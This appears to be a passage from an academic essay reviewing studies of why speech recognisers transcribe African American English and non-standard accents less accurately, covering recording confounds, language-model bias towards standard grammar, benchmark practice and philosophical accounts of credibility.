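Black men had the highest WER, at 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women. The difference between white men (0.21) and white women (0.17) was much smaller. The gap between Black men and women may be larger because the men in the sample used more features of AAE. A linguist listened to 150 snippets and calculated the dialect density of each, which is the number of AAE features divided by the number of words. For example, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name" has five features in 13 words, a density of 0.38. Two features are grammatical (*done changed*, and *name* without a plural *-s*) and three are in pronunciation, such as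 dropping the *t* of *at*. The men averaged 0.13 and the women 0.096.

Density also rose with the error rate from place to place:

| Site | Speakers | Median WER | Dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Washington, D.C. | 39 Black | 0.31 | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | 0.18 | not measured |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | 0.15 | not measured |

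The Rochester speakers were Black but used few AAE features, and the recognisers did almost as well on them as on white Californians. This suggests that race predicted errors because it predicted dialect. But the study had only 13 speakers from Rochester, so the result could also be an accident of who agreed to an interview. Koenecke and colleagues don't claim that the pattern holds for these places generally.

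### Why the researchers blamed the acoustic models

In a recogniser, an acoustic model matches words to the sound and a language model estimates which words are likely to occur together. Either could have caused the gap.

Koenecke and colleagues found little evidence that the systems had trouble with Black speakers' vocabulary or grammar. They estimated each system's vocabulary from the words it produced in the test. Google's included at least 98.7 per cent of the words that Black speakers used and 98.6 per cent of those that white speakers used. The companies' language models were not public, so the researchers substituted three that were, including OpenAI's GPT-2, and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of next words that are plausible under the model at each point, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 45 on Black speakers' snippets and 55 on white speakers', perhaps because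 the Black speakers used fewer different words. Individual AAE sentences without *is* or *are* did have high perplexity, but there were too few of them to reverse the average.

The researchers then looked for short phrases that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said, such as "and then a lot of the". They found 206 matches of five to eight words. Since the words were identical, any difference in errors had to come from the sound. WER ranged from 0.13 for Black speakers and 0.07 for white speakers with Microsoft's system to 0.28 and 0.12 with Apple's. The averages across the five systems were about 0.19 and 0.10, still a ratio of about two to one.

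From this, Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were at fault, probably because the companies had trained them on too little Black speech, though they could not check the training data. Phrases that both groups said are unlikely to contain much distinctively AAE grammar, so the phrase test shows that sound alone can produce a gap but does not rule out that grammar adds to it. The absolute gap on these phrases was about 0.10, smaller than the 0.16 in the full comparison.

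A bigger difficulty is that the identical phrases still came from two collections of recordings. If the Black speakers' recordings had worse sound quality, a phrase like "and then a lot of the" would be harder to recognise in them whatever the speaker's accent.

### Tape, microphones and Princeville

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, developed this into the strongest technical objection to the 2020 result. They call the problem confounding by provenance. Poor equipment raises the error rate for any speaker, because hiss or a distant microphone can hide the small differences in sound between words. If researchers recorded one dialect on worse equipment than the other, errors caused by the equipment will look like errors caused by the dialect.

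Koenecke and colleagues disclosed that the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette in 2004, while the other four sites had digital recordings from 2014 to 2017. They thought this unlikely to affect their main results. Their human transcribers marked something as unintelligible in 16 per cent of the CORAAL snippets and 11 per cent of the Californian ones, perhaps because the CORAAL sound was poorer or the transcribers knew the dialect less well. Leaving out snippets with questionable content barely changed the error rates.

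Li and colleagues ran OpenAI's Whisper on a larger release of CORAAL. Its WER was 56 per cent on the Princeville interviews but only 25 to 27 per cent on those from two places in Georgia. The gap surprised them because they considered the places similar in geography and history. They then tested Whisper on 316 utterances from *This Side of the River*, a documentary in which Princeville residents answer similar questions, recorded with professional equipment. The WER fell to 29.31 per cent, so better sound seemed to remove nearly half of the errors.

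That is a large effect, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between Black and white speakers comes from recording quality. Li and colleagues tested no white speakers and don't say how much of the 2020 gap they attribute to recording quality. For a rough estimate, we can assume that better equipment would have cut Princeville's median in the 2020 study by the same proportion, from 0.38 to about 0.20. The racial gap, calculated by weighting each site's median by its number of speakers, would then shrink by about a third, from about 0.15 to about 0.10.

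Even this may overstate the effect of the equipment. The people in the film were not necessarily the people in the interviews, and a film-maker has good reason to keep the clearest speech. Princeville's language also seems to be unusual in ways that recording equipment could not cause. When Li and colleagues trained small language models on the written transcripts from each place, Princeville's were the hardest to predict. CORAAL also contains two sets of interviews from Washington, one recorded on tape and one digitally. Whisper's WER on whole interviews was 22.12 per cent for the tape recordings and 19.78 per cent for the digital ones, so tape made little difference there, if the speakers were otherwise comparable.

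The digital Washington interviews supplied more than half of the Black speakers in the 2020 study. Their median WER was 0.31, far above Sacramento's 0.18, and cassette recording cannot explain the difference. But digital recordings can also be poor. Li and colleagues found high error rates for interviews from the Lower East Side of New York, where the interviewees had no microphone of their own. The Californian recordings may therefore have been cleaner.

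Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, also compared CORAAL with a different collection, and they concede that recording quality and transcription practice may have added to the gap they measured. Any comparison of two collections leaves this doubt, so it is better to take all the speakers from one.

### Speakers from one collection

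For the Pacific Northwest English corpus, linguists at the University of Washington recorded long-term residents of Washington State from several ethnic groups under consistent conditions. Because the speakers all live in one state, the corpus addresses the worry that the 2020 study compared Black speakers from the East with white speakers from California. In 2022, Scott, Liang and colleagues tested recognisers from four of the five companies on 16 of these speakers reading aloud, and they published the results in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025). Their speakers included Mexican Americans, whom they call ChicanX, and members of the Yakama Nation, a Native American people.

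| System | White | African American | Yakama | ChicanX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Mean | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

In Scott and colleagues' study, the African American speakers' mean word error rate (WER) was a third higher than the white speakers', compared with more than four-fifths higher in the 2020 study. The matched recordings could explain the smaller gap, but so could the newer systems and the fact that people use fewer dialect features when they read aloud than when they chat. Scott and colleagues write that the gaps were consistent across systems, but in their own figures IBM's recogniser had no gap. In the 2023 thesis behind the study, Scott also tested an older IBM model, which had a WER of 26 per cent for African American speakers and 22 per cent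 for white speakers.

The sample is very small. Scott and colleagues say that each group had four speakers, but the thesis lists three African American, four white, four ChicanX and five Yakama speakers. One unusual voice could move a group's average a long way. According to the thesis, the ChicanX and Yakama speakers also read a different list of words from the others, so the comparison between Black and white speakers is cleaner.

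Scott and colleagues attribute the gap to pronunciation, especially of vowels. For example, some speakers pronounce *caught* and *cot* differently, and the recognisers sometimes wrote "cot" when such a speaker said *caught*. This happened more often with African American speakers than with white speakers, but it was rare with both. Apple's system made 1,854 errors on the African American speakers, and only 13 coincided with any of the three pronunciation features that the study tabulates, so those features can't account for a ten-point gap. Pronunciation may still explain the gap, but most of the evidence for that comes from elsewhere.

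In *Uneven success*, Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew (2022) tested Microsoft's recogniser on the same corpus, but included conversation as well as reading. They searched the errors by hand for those that matched a known dialect feature. Non-white speakers had more of these errors than white speakers, and such features accounted for 20 per cent of all errors.

In a 2021 talk with the same title, Wassink gave early figures for dialect-linked errors per hundred words: 1.6 for white speakers, 3.6 for African Americans, 6.3 for Yakama speakers and 6.6 for ChicanX speakers. These figures leave out mistakes with no obvious connection to dialect, so they are not word error rates. The sample was again only 16 speakers. Wassink listed the differences between white speakers and the Yakama and ChicanX groups as statistically significant. She did not list the difference between Black and white speakers,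 although the rate for Black speakers was more than twice as high.

Taken alone, the Pacific Northwest studies offer suggestive evidence on Black and white speakers and stronger evidence on the other groups. Two other projects help. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and white patients talking with nurses in home healthcare. A review of medical speech recognition, *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, reports that the median WER with Amazon's general transcription service was 50 per cent for Black patients and 33 per cent for white patients. This 17-point gap is about as large as the one in 2020, and it was found in everyday talk rather than reading.

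The other project, *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), directly addresses recording quality. It used Fair-Speech, a collection in which 593 people read out commands for a voice assistant. The researchers estimated how noisy each recording was and adjusted the error rates for it. Differences between ethnic groups remained in all 34 versions of Whisper they tested. The adjustment increased the ratio between the worst-served and best-served groups by 15 per cent on average, so noise had been hiding some of the disparity. Their measure doesn't detect echo or some kinds of distortion, which could still matter.

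Li and colleagues were right that the 2020 study did not separate the effects of dialect and equipment, so its figure of 0.35 is probably too high. But the gap between Black and white speakers also appears when the equipment is the same, and it has persisted in later systems. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared nine recognisers, and all of them had higher error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers.

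### What an error gap shows about credibility

The recognisers transcribed Black speakers less accurately than white speakers. Nobody in these experiments believed or disbelieved anyone, so neither Medina's sense of credibility excess nor Davis's applies.

Koenecke and colleagues describe the harm mainly as reduced access, because people get less use from dictation and voice assistants that misunderstand them. They also mention employers who use recognisers to assess job interviews and courts that might use them for transcripts. In both settings, somebody forms an opinion of the speaker, and recognition errors can lower it.

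Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when they used software to rate the quality of what tutors said to their students. Black tutors scored higher than white tutors on human transcripts, but this advantage was no longer evident on a recogniser's transcripts. Training the recogniser further on Black speech reduced the problem but did not remove it. The Black tutors got less credit than their work deserved, which resembles a credibility deficit, though the software judged their teaching, not their truthfulness. Fricker's account also requires prejudice, and it is unclear where that came in, since nobody had to think badly of the tutors for this to happen.

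Error rates are also part of the evidence about how far to trust a transcript. Suppose an employer knows only that a recogniser has an average WER of 0.27, the average of the two groups in the 2020 study, and trusts every transcript accordingly. The employer will trust Anna's transcript, at 0.19, a little less than it deserves, and Ben's, at 0.35, more than it deserves. If Ben then says that his transcript is wrong, the employer will give it too much weight against his word. The credibility excess belongs to the transcript, not to Anna, who has no part in the dispute. An employer who had looked up the error rates for speakers like Ben would have more reason to take his word for what he said.

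## Why recognisers restore standard grammar

Koenecke and colleagues blamed the acoustic models, which match words to sound. But a recogniser also estimates how likely a sequence of words is, and these estimates can make it transcribe an AAE sentence as a standard one even when the sound fits the AAE sentence better.

### Weighing sound against expectation

A recogniser with a separate language model gives each candidate string of words two scores and adds them. It picks the string *w* that maximises:

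log P(audio | *w*) + *k* log P(*w*)

The first term measures how likely these sounds would be if the speaker had said *w*. The second measures how likely anyone is to say *w* at all, and *k* sets its weight. When *k* is 1, the formula amounts to Bayes' rule, the standard way of combining a prior expectation with new evidence. Engineers usually try several values of *k* and keep the one that gives the fewest errors on a set of trial recordings. If hardly anyone in those recordings speaks AAE, they will choose a value that suits standard speech.

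Suppose someone says "she happy". The numbers below are invented logarithms of probabilities. They are negative, and a number closer to zero means a higher probability.

| Candidate | Sound | Wording | Total at *k* = 1 | Total at *k* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she happy | −10 | −9 | −19 | −13.6 |
| she's happy | −12 | −5 | −17 | −14.0 |

At *k* = 1 the standard sentence scores higher, although it fits the sound worse. At *k* = 0.4 the spoken sentence scores higher, and the two tie at *k* = 0.5. If these scores are natural logarithms, the sound is about 7.4 times as likely given "she happy" as given "she's happy", but the language model makes "she's happy" about 55 times as likely as "she happy" before the sound is considered.

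Lowering *k* also weakens expectations that help the recogniser, such as the one that someone who "took a tes'" took a *test*, not a *Tess*. The alternative is to keep *k* and change the language model's scores, for example by training it on more AAE. If it then scored "she happy" at −6, that sentence would outscore "she's happy" at *k* = 1, by −16 to −17. A clearly spoken "she's happy" would still be transcribed with the verb, because swapping the two sound scores gives totals of −15 for "she's happy" and −18 for "she happy".

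Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, tried something like this with wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that normally works without a separate language model. They added one trained on transcripts of Black speakers in Washington, D.C., and tested it on words whose endings speakers often reduce, as in *tes'* or *walkin'*. Errors on these words fell from 12,734 to 8,283, or by about 35 per cent. The test used the same interviews whose transcripts had trained the language model, so the benefit would probably be smaller with new speakers. Still, a language model's strong expectations don't have to work against AAE speakers if they come from the way those speakers talk.

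### Expectations inside a single network

End-to-end recognisers such as Whisper, which use a single network, may have no separate language model. They learn expectations anyway, because they learn from transcripts. *Minimum Word Error Rate Training with Language Model Fusion* (2021) calls the result an internal language model, which reflects the text the network learned from. *Acoustic Model Fusion for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2023) splits the network's estimate into the same two ingredients as before:

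P(*w* | audio) = P(audio | *w*) P(*w*) / P(audio)

The difference is that the network has learned to process sound and predict words together, and engineers have no setting for the weight of its word predictions. They can add an external language model, but the internal one still affects the output. They can also estimate the internal model by removing the contribution of the part of the network that processes sound, and then subtract that estimate from the recogniser's scores. The survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023) describes this as a way to reduce bias from the training text when moving a recogniser to a new kind of material. The same technique might weaken a bias towards standard grammar.

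Whisper restores standard grammar for some speakers. *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language* (2024) gives hand-picked examples in which it changed a learner's "have" to "has", "for fly" to "to fly", and "do" to "is". Unlike a learner's "for fly", an AAE speaker's "she happy" is not a mistake, but both are unlikely wordings for a network trained mostly on standard text.

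Favouring likely wording can also change far more than grammar. In one example from *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, a speaker with an Indian accent said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and a large version of Whisper transcribed it as the much more likely "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

### Habitual *be*

Habitual *be* is a useful test of expectation because it sounds the same as any other *be*. Martin and Tang found 376 examples of it in the CORAAL interviews and compared them with 2,974 examples of ordinary *be*, as in "they might be in the house". They tested Google's recogniser and DeepSpeech, an open-source system from Mozilla. They counted a *be* as correct only if it kept its role in the sentence. Transcribing "I be in my office" as "I'll be in my office" would therefore be an error, even though the transcript contains the word.

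Martin and Tang ran each recogniser once on the single utterance (the stretch of speech between two pauses) and once on the speaker's whole turn. The table shows how often the recognisers got *be* right.

| | Google, utterance | Google, turn | DeepSpeech, utterance | DeepSpeech, turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary *be* | 71.58% | 76.90% | 39.21% | 49.32% |
| Habitual *be* | 32.71% | 28.53% | 7.97% | 14.88% |

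Extra context helped Google's system with ordinary *be* but made it slightly worse at habitual *be*. The context may have strengthened a bias towards standard grammar, but this is weak evidence because DeepSpeech improved on both.

Recognisers also made more errors on the words around habitual *be*. With Google's system and single utterances, the words before it had a WER of 0.55, compared with 0.37 before ordinary *be*. Martin and Tang describe a domino effect, in which one wrong word makes another more likely. If a recogniser mistakes "melting" for "cooking", it is more likely to write "rice" when the speaker says "ice".

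Habitual *be* remained harder to recognise after Martin and Tang controlled for background noise, speaking rate, the amount of context, errors on nearby words and differences between speakers. All the speech came from CORAAL, so the result doesn't depend on comparing two collections. Martin and Tang did not have access to Google's language model, so they inferred its role from the errors. Neighbouring words could also sound different in sentences with habitual *be*, so some of the problem may be acoustic.

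### A missing verb and a shortened word

Mojarad and Tang (2026) compared a feature of grammar, the null copula (as in "They walking too fast"), with one of pronunciation, the simplified final consonant cluster (as in *tes'*). They used 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from CORAAL.

The five recognisers tested were two Kaldi systems, two versions of wav2vec 2.0, and the smallest English-only version of Whisper. The Kaldi systems have separate acoustic and language models and differ mainly in how many hours of speech they were trained on. The two versions of wav2vec 2.0 differ in size, and both ran without a separate language model.

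| Recogniser | Overall WER | Increase in WER when *is* or *are* is missing | Odds of getting a word right with its full cluster, relative to a simplified one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours | 56.4% | 9.7 points | 2.14 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 13.6 points | 2.16 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 11.1 points | 1.93 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 13.0 points | 1.56 |
| Whisper tiny | 28.5% | 11.7 points | 1.23 |

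The missing verb raised the error rate substantially in every system. Mojarad and Tang compared 1,131 utterances without the verb with 1,575 that included it. None of the utterances contained a word ending in a consonant cluster that could be simplified.

Simplified clusters mainly affected the word they were in. With an odds ratio of 2.16, for example, a recogniser that got 60 per cent of words with simplified clusters right would get about 76 per cent right when speakers pronounced the full cluster. The effect on the error rate of the whole utterance was at most 3.2 points, and for four of the five systems it was no longer detectable when each utterance was counted only once.

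The cluster result is hard to interpret. A program labelled which clusters speakers had simplified, and its labels matched one human annotator's in 64 per cent of cases and another's in only 41 per cent. The annotators agreed with each other in just 60 per cent. Random labelling mistakes tend to make a difference look smaller, so the real effect may be larger. But wav2vec 2.0 sometimes wrote *tes*, as the speaker had pronounced it, which counted as an error because the reference transcript had *test*.

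The size of the null copula effect is about what restoration would produce. In an eight-word utterance, writing "she's" for "she" adds one error, which raises the word error rate by 12.5 points. But an error on any other word would add as much. Mojarad and Tang did not check what the recognisers wrote where the verb was missing, and they treat restoration as a hypothesis. Utterances with and without the verb also came partly from different sets of interviews, so recording quality may account for some of the effect.

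If separate language models were solely responsible, wav2vec 2.0 should have handled the missing verb better than Kaldi, but it didn't. It may have learned common word sequences from the audiobooks it was trained on. Mojarad and Tang cite research suggesting that it relies on predictable wording more than an older system with a separate language model does. They also cite an experiment in which Whisper and two other recognisers outperformed human listeners on coherent sentences but only roughly matched them when the words were scrambled. A dialect feature that changes the sequence of words could therefore cause errors in many kinds of recogniser.

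Mojarad and Tang suggest running matched recognisers with and without an external language model and counting how often each adds the verb. This would test restoration much better than error rates do.

### Why the two effects add

Given the domino effect, two AAE features in one utterance might do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if an utterance loses 12 points for a missing verb alone and 2 for a simplified cluster alone, one with both would lose 14 if the effects add and more if they compound. Mojarad and Tang looked for compounding in 2,439 utterances where both features could occur, and found no good evidence of it.

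Their explanation is that the features act at different levels. A simplified cluster changes the sound of a word that is still there, while the null copula changes the structure of the sentence. The effects also differ greatly in size, which makes addition plausible but compounding hard to detect, because multiplying an effect close to zero leaves it close to zero. The results are still consistent with a combined effect up to about four points larger than the sum of the separate effects, or eight points smaller.

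The word with the cluster provides a better test. A missing verb elsewhere in the utterance made all five recognisers less likely to get that word right, but the effect was about the same for full and simplified clusters. Mojarad and Tang ran 30 tests for an interaction between the features, and one was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce one or two.

### What larger models improved

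The large version of wav2vec 2.0 had an overall error rate 5.8 points lower than the base version. Training Kaldi on ten times as much speech lowered its error rate by 1.1 points. In both pairs, the missing verb raised the error rate more in the better system than in the weaker one. Mojarad and Tang did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that a larger model or more data reduced the problem. They did not test the larger versions of Whisper, or newer recognisers that pass the sound to a large language model.

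*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* did test such recognisers and concludes that large language models don't widen racial gaps. It bases this on the ratio between the worst-served and best-served of seven ethnic groups. But the gap between Black and white speakers was wider for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which uses a large language model, than for Whisper's older large-v3 model. Whisper had error rates of 10.2 per cent for Black speakers and 9.4 per cent for white speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was more accurate for both groups, with rates of 8.5 and 2.8 per cent, but white speakers benefited much more.

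The two systems also learned from different recordings, so the language model may not be the reason. Everyone in this test read out the same sentences, and expecting standard wording would mostly help with those. The results therefore can't show what happens when someone says "she happy".

### How little AAE the training data contains

Language models learn from large collections of text which word sequences are likely. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found that AAE was underrepresented in every collection they studied, and that many of the documents misrepresented how people naturally use it. According to Mojarad and Tang's summary of that work, AAE makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents. Common filters for text quality also remove AAE more often than mainstream English. Adding more text would therefore not help much if it misrepresented AAE or if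 the filters removed it.

Dialect grammar is also scarce in collections of recorded speech. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2022 study by Joshua Martin, which found that habitual *be*, *ain't* and the *done* of "it done changed" were all infrequent in four widely used collections. Three of the four were among the sources for DeepSpeech, which got fewer than 8 per cent of habitual *be*s right in single utterances.

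In the decoding formula, a wording that is 500 times rarer than another starts about 6.2 points behind at *k* = 1, and the sound has to make up the difference. We can't get the ratio for a particular sentence from the share of AAE documents. Koenecke and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of some sentences directly; perplexity is lower for more predictable wording. "Where they from?" had a perplexity of 570, compared with 20 when *are* was included, and "he a pastor" had 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". "We able to fight for the cause" hardly differed from the standard version, at 54 and 51.

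These figures can exaggerate the disadvantage, because perplexity is averaged over the words in a sentence. A recogniser compares the probabilities of whole sentences, and the standard version has an extra item to predict. By a rough calculation from the published figures, GPT-2 rates "Where are they from?" as at least 40 times as likely as "Where they from?", but gives the two versions of "he a pastor" fairly similar probabilities. The preference for standard grammar seems strong in some sentences and weak or absent in others.

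### How this fits with the 2020 study

The results for identical phrases in Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 study suggest that recognisers struggle with the sound of AAE, while Martin and Tang and the 2026 study suggest that they struggle with its grammar too. Both can be right, because AAE grammar was rare in the speech that Koenecke and colleagues tested.

A linguist counted the dialect features in 150 snippets, which averaged 47 words each. The average snippet contained 3.5 AAE features of pronunciation but only 0.5 of grammar. If each grammatical feature caused one extra error, grammar would add about one percentage point to the error rate (0.5 / 47). Even at three errors per feature, it would add only about three points, compared with a gap of 16 points between Black and white speakers.

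An average over long stretches of speech can hide a serious problem with particular sentences. Grammar probably explains little of the 2020 gap, but it may still affect whether a recogniser transcribes "I be in my office" correctly.

### Expecting words and believing people

A strong expectation of standard wording partly resembles credibility excess in Medina's sense. The probabilities of all possible sentences must add up to one, so a language model that makes "she's happy" more likely has to make other sentences less likely. Sentences that could explain the same sound compete with each other, much as Anna's and Ben's contradictory statements competed for the hearer's belief. Privileged speakers tend to use the favoured wording, so the harm falls mostly on other people.

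It has nothing in common with excess in Davis's sense, because the formula doesn't treat AAE speakers as having special knowledge or as spokespeople for their group.

The resemblance to Medina's sense is limited too, because credibility belongs to people. A recogniser that writes "she's happy" has selected the words that someone probably said, without judging whether the statement is true or whether the speaker is honest or competent. The expectation in the formula doesn't depend on who is speaking. If Anna said "she happy" and the scores were the same, the recogniser would add the verb for her too, but Ben is worse off because he says such sentences more often.

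The expectation may still be stronger than the evidence warrants. In the invented example, the language model makes "she's happy" 55 times as likely as "she happy" before any sound comes in. That ratio may be accurate for the text the model learned from, but suppose that Ben leaves out the verb half the time in sentences like this. The two wordings should then start equally likely, and if they were the only candidates, the sound would give "she happy" a probability of about 88 per cent. With the model's 55-to-1 expectation and *k* = 1, it gets only about 12 per cent.

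The recogniser therefore assigns more confidence to the standard sentence than the evidence about Ben supports. This is excess confidence in a wording rather than in a privileged speaker.

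## Sixteen recognisers released from 2021 to 2025

Since Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 study, developers have built much larger recognisers and trained them on far more speech, often hoping that scale would also fix the poor recognition of neglected accents. Metzger and colleagues tested whether it had, using 16 systems that Mozilla, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Alibaba, NVIDIA and Google released between October 2021 and November 2025.

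### Comparing the standard accent with the hardest one

Metzger and colleagues wanted accent-labelled recordings that the developers had not used in their own tests. They started with 39 collections and kept four, which they divided into eight datasets. In the Speech Accent Archive, everyone reads the same paragraph about a shopping errand. In L2-Arctic, speakers of six other languages read English sentences and, in a small second part, describe a picture story. ALLSSTAR supplied four datasets, in which speakers read from *The Little Prince*, the Declaration of Human Rights and two lists of short sentences. OpenSLR83 covers regional accents of Britain and Ireland.

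In each dataset, the researchers found the accent with the highest average WER across the 16 systems. For each system, they then subtracted the standard accent's WER from the WER for this highest-error accent. The standard accent was Mainstream US English, except in OpenSLR83, where it was Standard Southern British English.

The paper used a rank correlation to test whether these gaps shrank over time, comparing the systems' order by release date with their order by gap size. The correlation would be −1 if every new system had a smaller gap than the one before, and close to 0 if release date made no difference.

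The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading *The Little Prince*. The gap narrowed significantly in only two of the eight datasets, OpenSLR83 (a correlation of −0.75) and the scripted part of L2-Arctic (−0.60). In L2-Arctic, the system that did best with Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. In OpenSLR83, the gap widened again over the last few releases, and with the newest system, Meta's Omnilingual, it was back to its average for the whole period.

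In the other six results, a moderate decline could easily have gone undetected, because with only 16 systems a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to be significant. Four of the datasets also use the same ALLSSTAR speakers. When the datasets are grouped by collection, the gap declined significantly in two of the four collections. The gaps clearly remained large, but they may have been slowly shrinking.

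### Setbacks between releases

Metzger and colleagues also measured how much accuracy each accent lost when a later system did worse than an earlier one. They compared every system with all its predecessors and averaged only the increases in error rate. If three successive systems had error rates of 10, 30 and 20 per cent, the increases would be 20 points (first to second) and 10 points (first to third), for an average of 15.

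| Dataset | Standard accent | Selected minority accent | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, scripted | 3.9 | Vietnamese, 11.4 | yes |
| L2-Arctic, spontaneous | 7.5 | Korean, 9.8 | yes |
| Speech Accent Archive | 11.6 | Korean, 11.7 | no |
| OpenSLR83 | 8.4 | Irish, 16.5 | no |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | 2.5 | Vietnamese, 3.6 | yes |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | 1.2 | Cantonese, 3.8 | yes |
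| ALLSSTAR, sentence list 1 | 2.3 | Nkore, 11.8 | yes |
| ALLSSTAR, sentence list 2 | 2.7 | Nkore, 14.1 | yes |

The average setback was larger for the minority accent in every dataset, but the difference was not significant in the Speech Accent Archive or OpenSLR83. In the Speech Accent Archive, the first version of OpenAI's Whisper did unusually badly on standard speakers, which raised their average setback.

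The largest single setback was 65 points, for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, on the second sentence list. It came between the second large version of Whisper and the next system on the researchers' timeline, Meta's MMS. MMS was a separate system, and Whisper users did not have to switch to it. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, and it often spelled out sounds without forming words. When a Korean speaker read "Please call Stella", it returned "please costella".

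NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen had an error rate of about 5 per cent on a leading public benchmark, but when a Nkore speaker read "draw me a sheep", it returned "turn me a say". Whisper, an earlier recogniser, transcribed the same phrase from that speaker correctly.

The same proportional increase in errors adds more percentage points for groups with high error rates. If a new release doubled every group's error rate, a group at 4 per cent would rise by four points and a group at 30 per cent by thirty. Larger setbacks for an accent can therefore occur even if developers didn't neglect it more with each release, though its speakers still face the extra errors.

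The British and Irish results complicate the pattern further. The average setback was larger for Southern English, the standard accent there, than for any of the five other accents in the collection except Irish English.

### What the developers tested

Metzger and colleagues then looked at which tests the developers had reported for their own systems. They counted 61 uses of benchmarks, which are shared test sets for comparing systems, and judged that 12 of these uses gave some consideration to accent diversity. Four of the ten model families had no test that considered accent diversity, while mainstream US English was always included.

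Metzger and colleagues did not count the CORAAL interviews with African American speakers among the 12, although OpenAI tested Whisper on them. They did count a collection of business meetings because most of the people in it are not native speakers of English. Adding CORAAL would raise the total only slightly, to 13 of 61.

The team uses these counts as evidence that benchmarks amount to an unwritten language policy. If nearly all developers test on the same variety, the effect is much like an official rule. The idea comes from earlier work by Nina Markl, who is on the team, and S. J. McNulty.

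The mechanism they propose resembles the way programmers rerun old tests after changing software to check that they haven't broken anything. Speech developers use benchmarks the same way when their main goal is something other than improving accuracy on them. The MMS team wanted more languages, and a team at Carnegie Mellon wanted an open replication of Whisper. Both reported that Whisper still outperformed their models on some standard benchmarks, and presented this as an acceptable trade-off. Their results would have shown a loss of accuracy on standard English but not on Nkore-accented English, which they hadn't tested.

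This is plausible, but Metzger and colleagues did not check whether systems whose developers tested more accents had smaller setbacks. MMS and Omnilingual had some of the largest setbacks and no accent-conscious tests. Three of Canary-Qwen's nine tests were accent-conscious, but it still got worse for Nkore speakers.

Standard speakers gain engineers' attention when their speech is given priority, but nobody believes them more as a result, so this priority is not a credibility excess in Medina's sense or in Davis's. It still has something in common with Medina's account, in which one group's advantage lowers others by comparison.

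### How an average hides a group

Even a benchmark that includes other accents may not protect them if developers only look at the average. Suppose that 95 per cent of the test speech is standard, with an error rate of 4 per cent, and the other 5 per cent has an error rate of 30 per cent. The average is:

0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.8 + 1.5 = 5.3 per cent

If engineers cut the second group's error rate from 30 to 20 per cent, those speakers get a large improvement, but the average falls by only 0.5 points, to 4.8 per cent. Engineers could lower the average by the same amount by cutting the standard group's error rate by about half a point.

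The average error rate can also fall while the smaller group's rate rises. If the rate for the standard dialect falls from 4 to 3 per cent and the other rises from 30 to 40, the average falls to 2.85 + 2.0 = 4.85 per cent. A developer who saw only the average would conclude that the new system was better. If the two groups counted equally, the average would have risen from 17 to 21.5 per cent.

A recogniser released in November 2026 showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. According to the *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), its average error rate on English fell from 5.28 per cent in the preview version to 5.22 per cent, but its error rate on a test of accented English rose from 14.75 to 15.27 per cent. The developers acknowledged the rise and said that accented speech needed more work.

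The most prominent public ranking has begun to report results by accent, but not in its main score. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced separate averages for American and non-American accents, based on recordings that the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Hugging Face says it leaves these recordings out of the default ranking because the firms that supplied them also sell speech data to developers, which could give some systems an advantage. The new recordings cover American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents, and none is labelled as AAE.

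A separate score for each accent can still hide large differences between its speakers. In *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition* (2021), Markl and Lai ran Google's recogniser on audio diaries from the Edinburgh area. Among six speakers of Scottish English, the error rate ranged from 20.9 to 88.9 per cent. The speaker with the highest rate used Scots words and made many false starts. The recogniser also had trouble with other people's hesitations.

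### Limits of the comparison

Seven of the eight datasets that Metzger and colleagues used compare standard American speakers mainly with people who learned English as a second language. Only OpenSLR83 covers regional accents of native speakers, and none tests AAE as a separate variety. Findings about Vietnamese or Nkore speakers may not apply to an AAE speaker who says "I be in my office".

Most of the speech was also read aloud. When everyone reads the same words, differences in topic can't explain the gap. In *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, Liu (2026) found that accounting for what people said, and for differences between individual speakers, removed many apparent gaps between groups. But scripted tests, like Fair-Speech, leave out dialect grammar.

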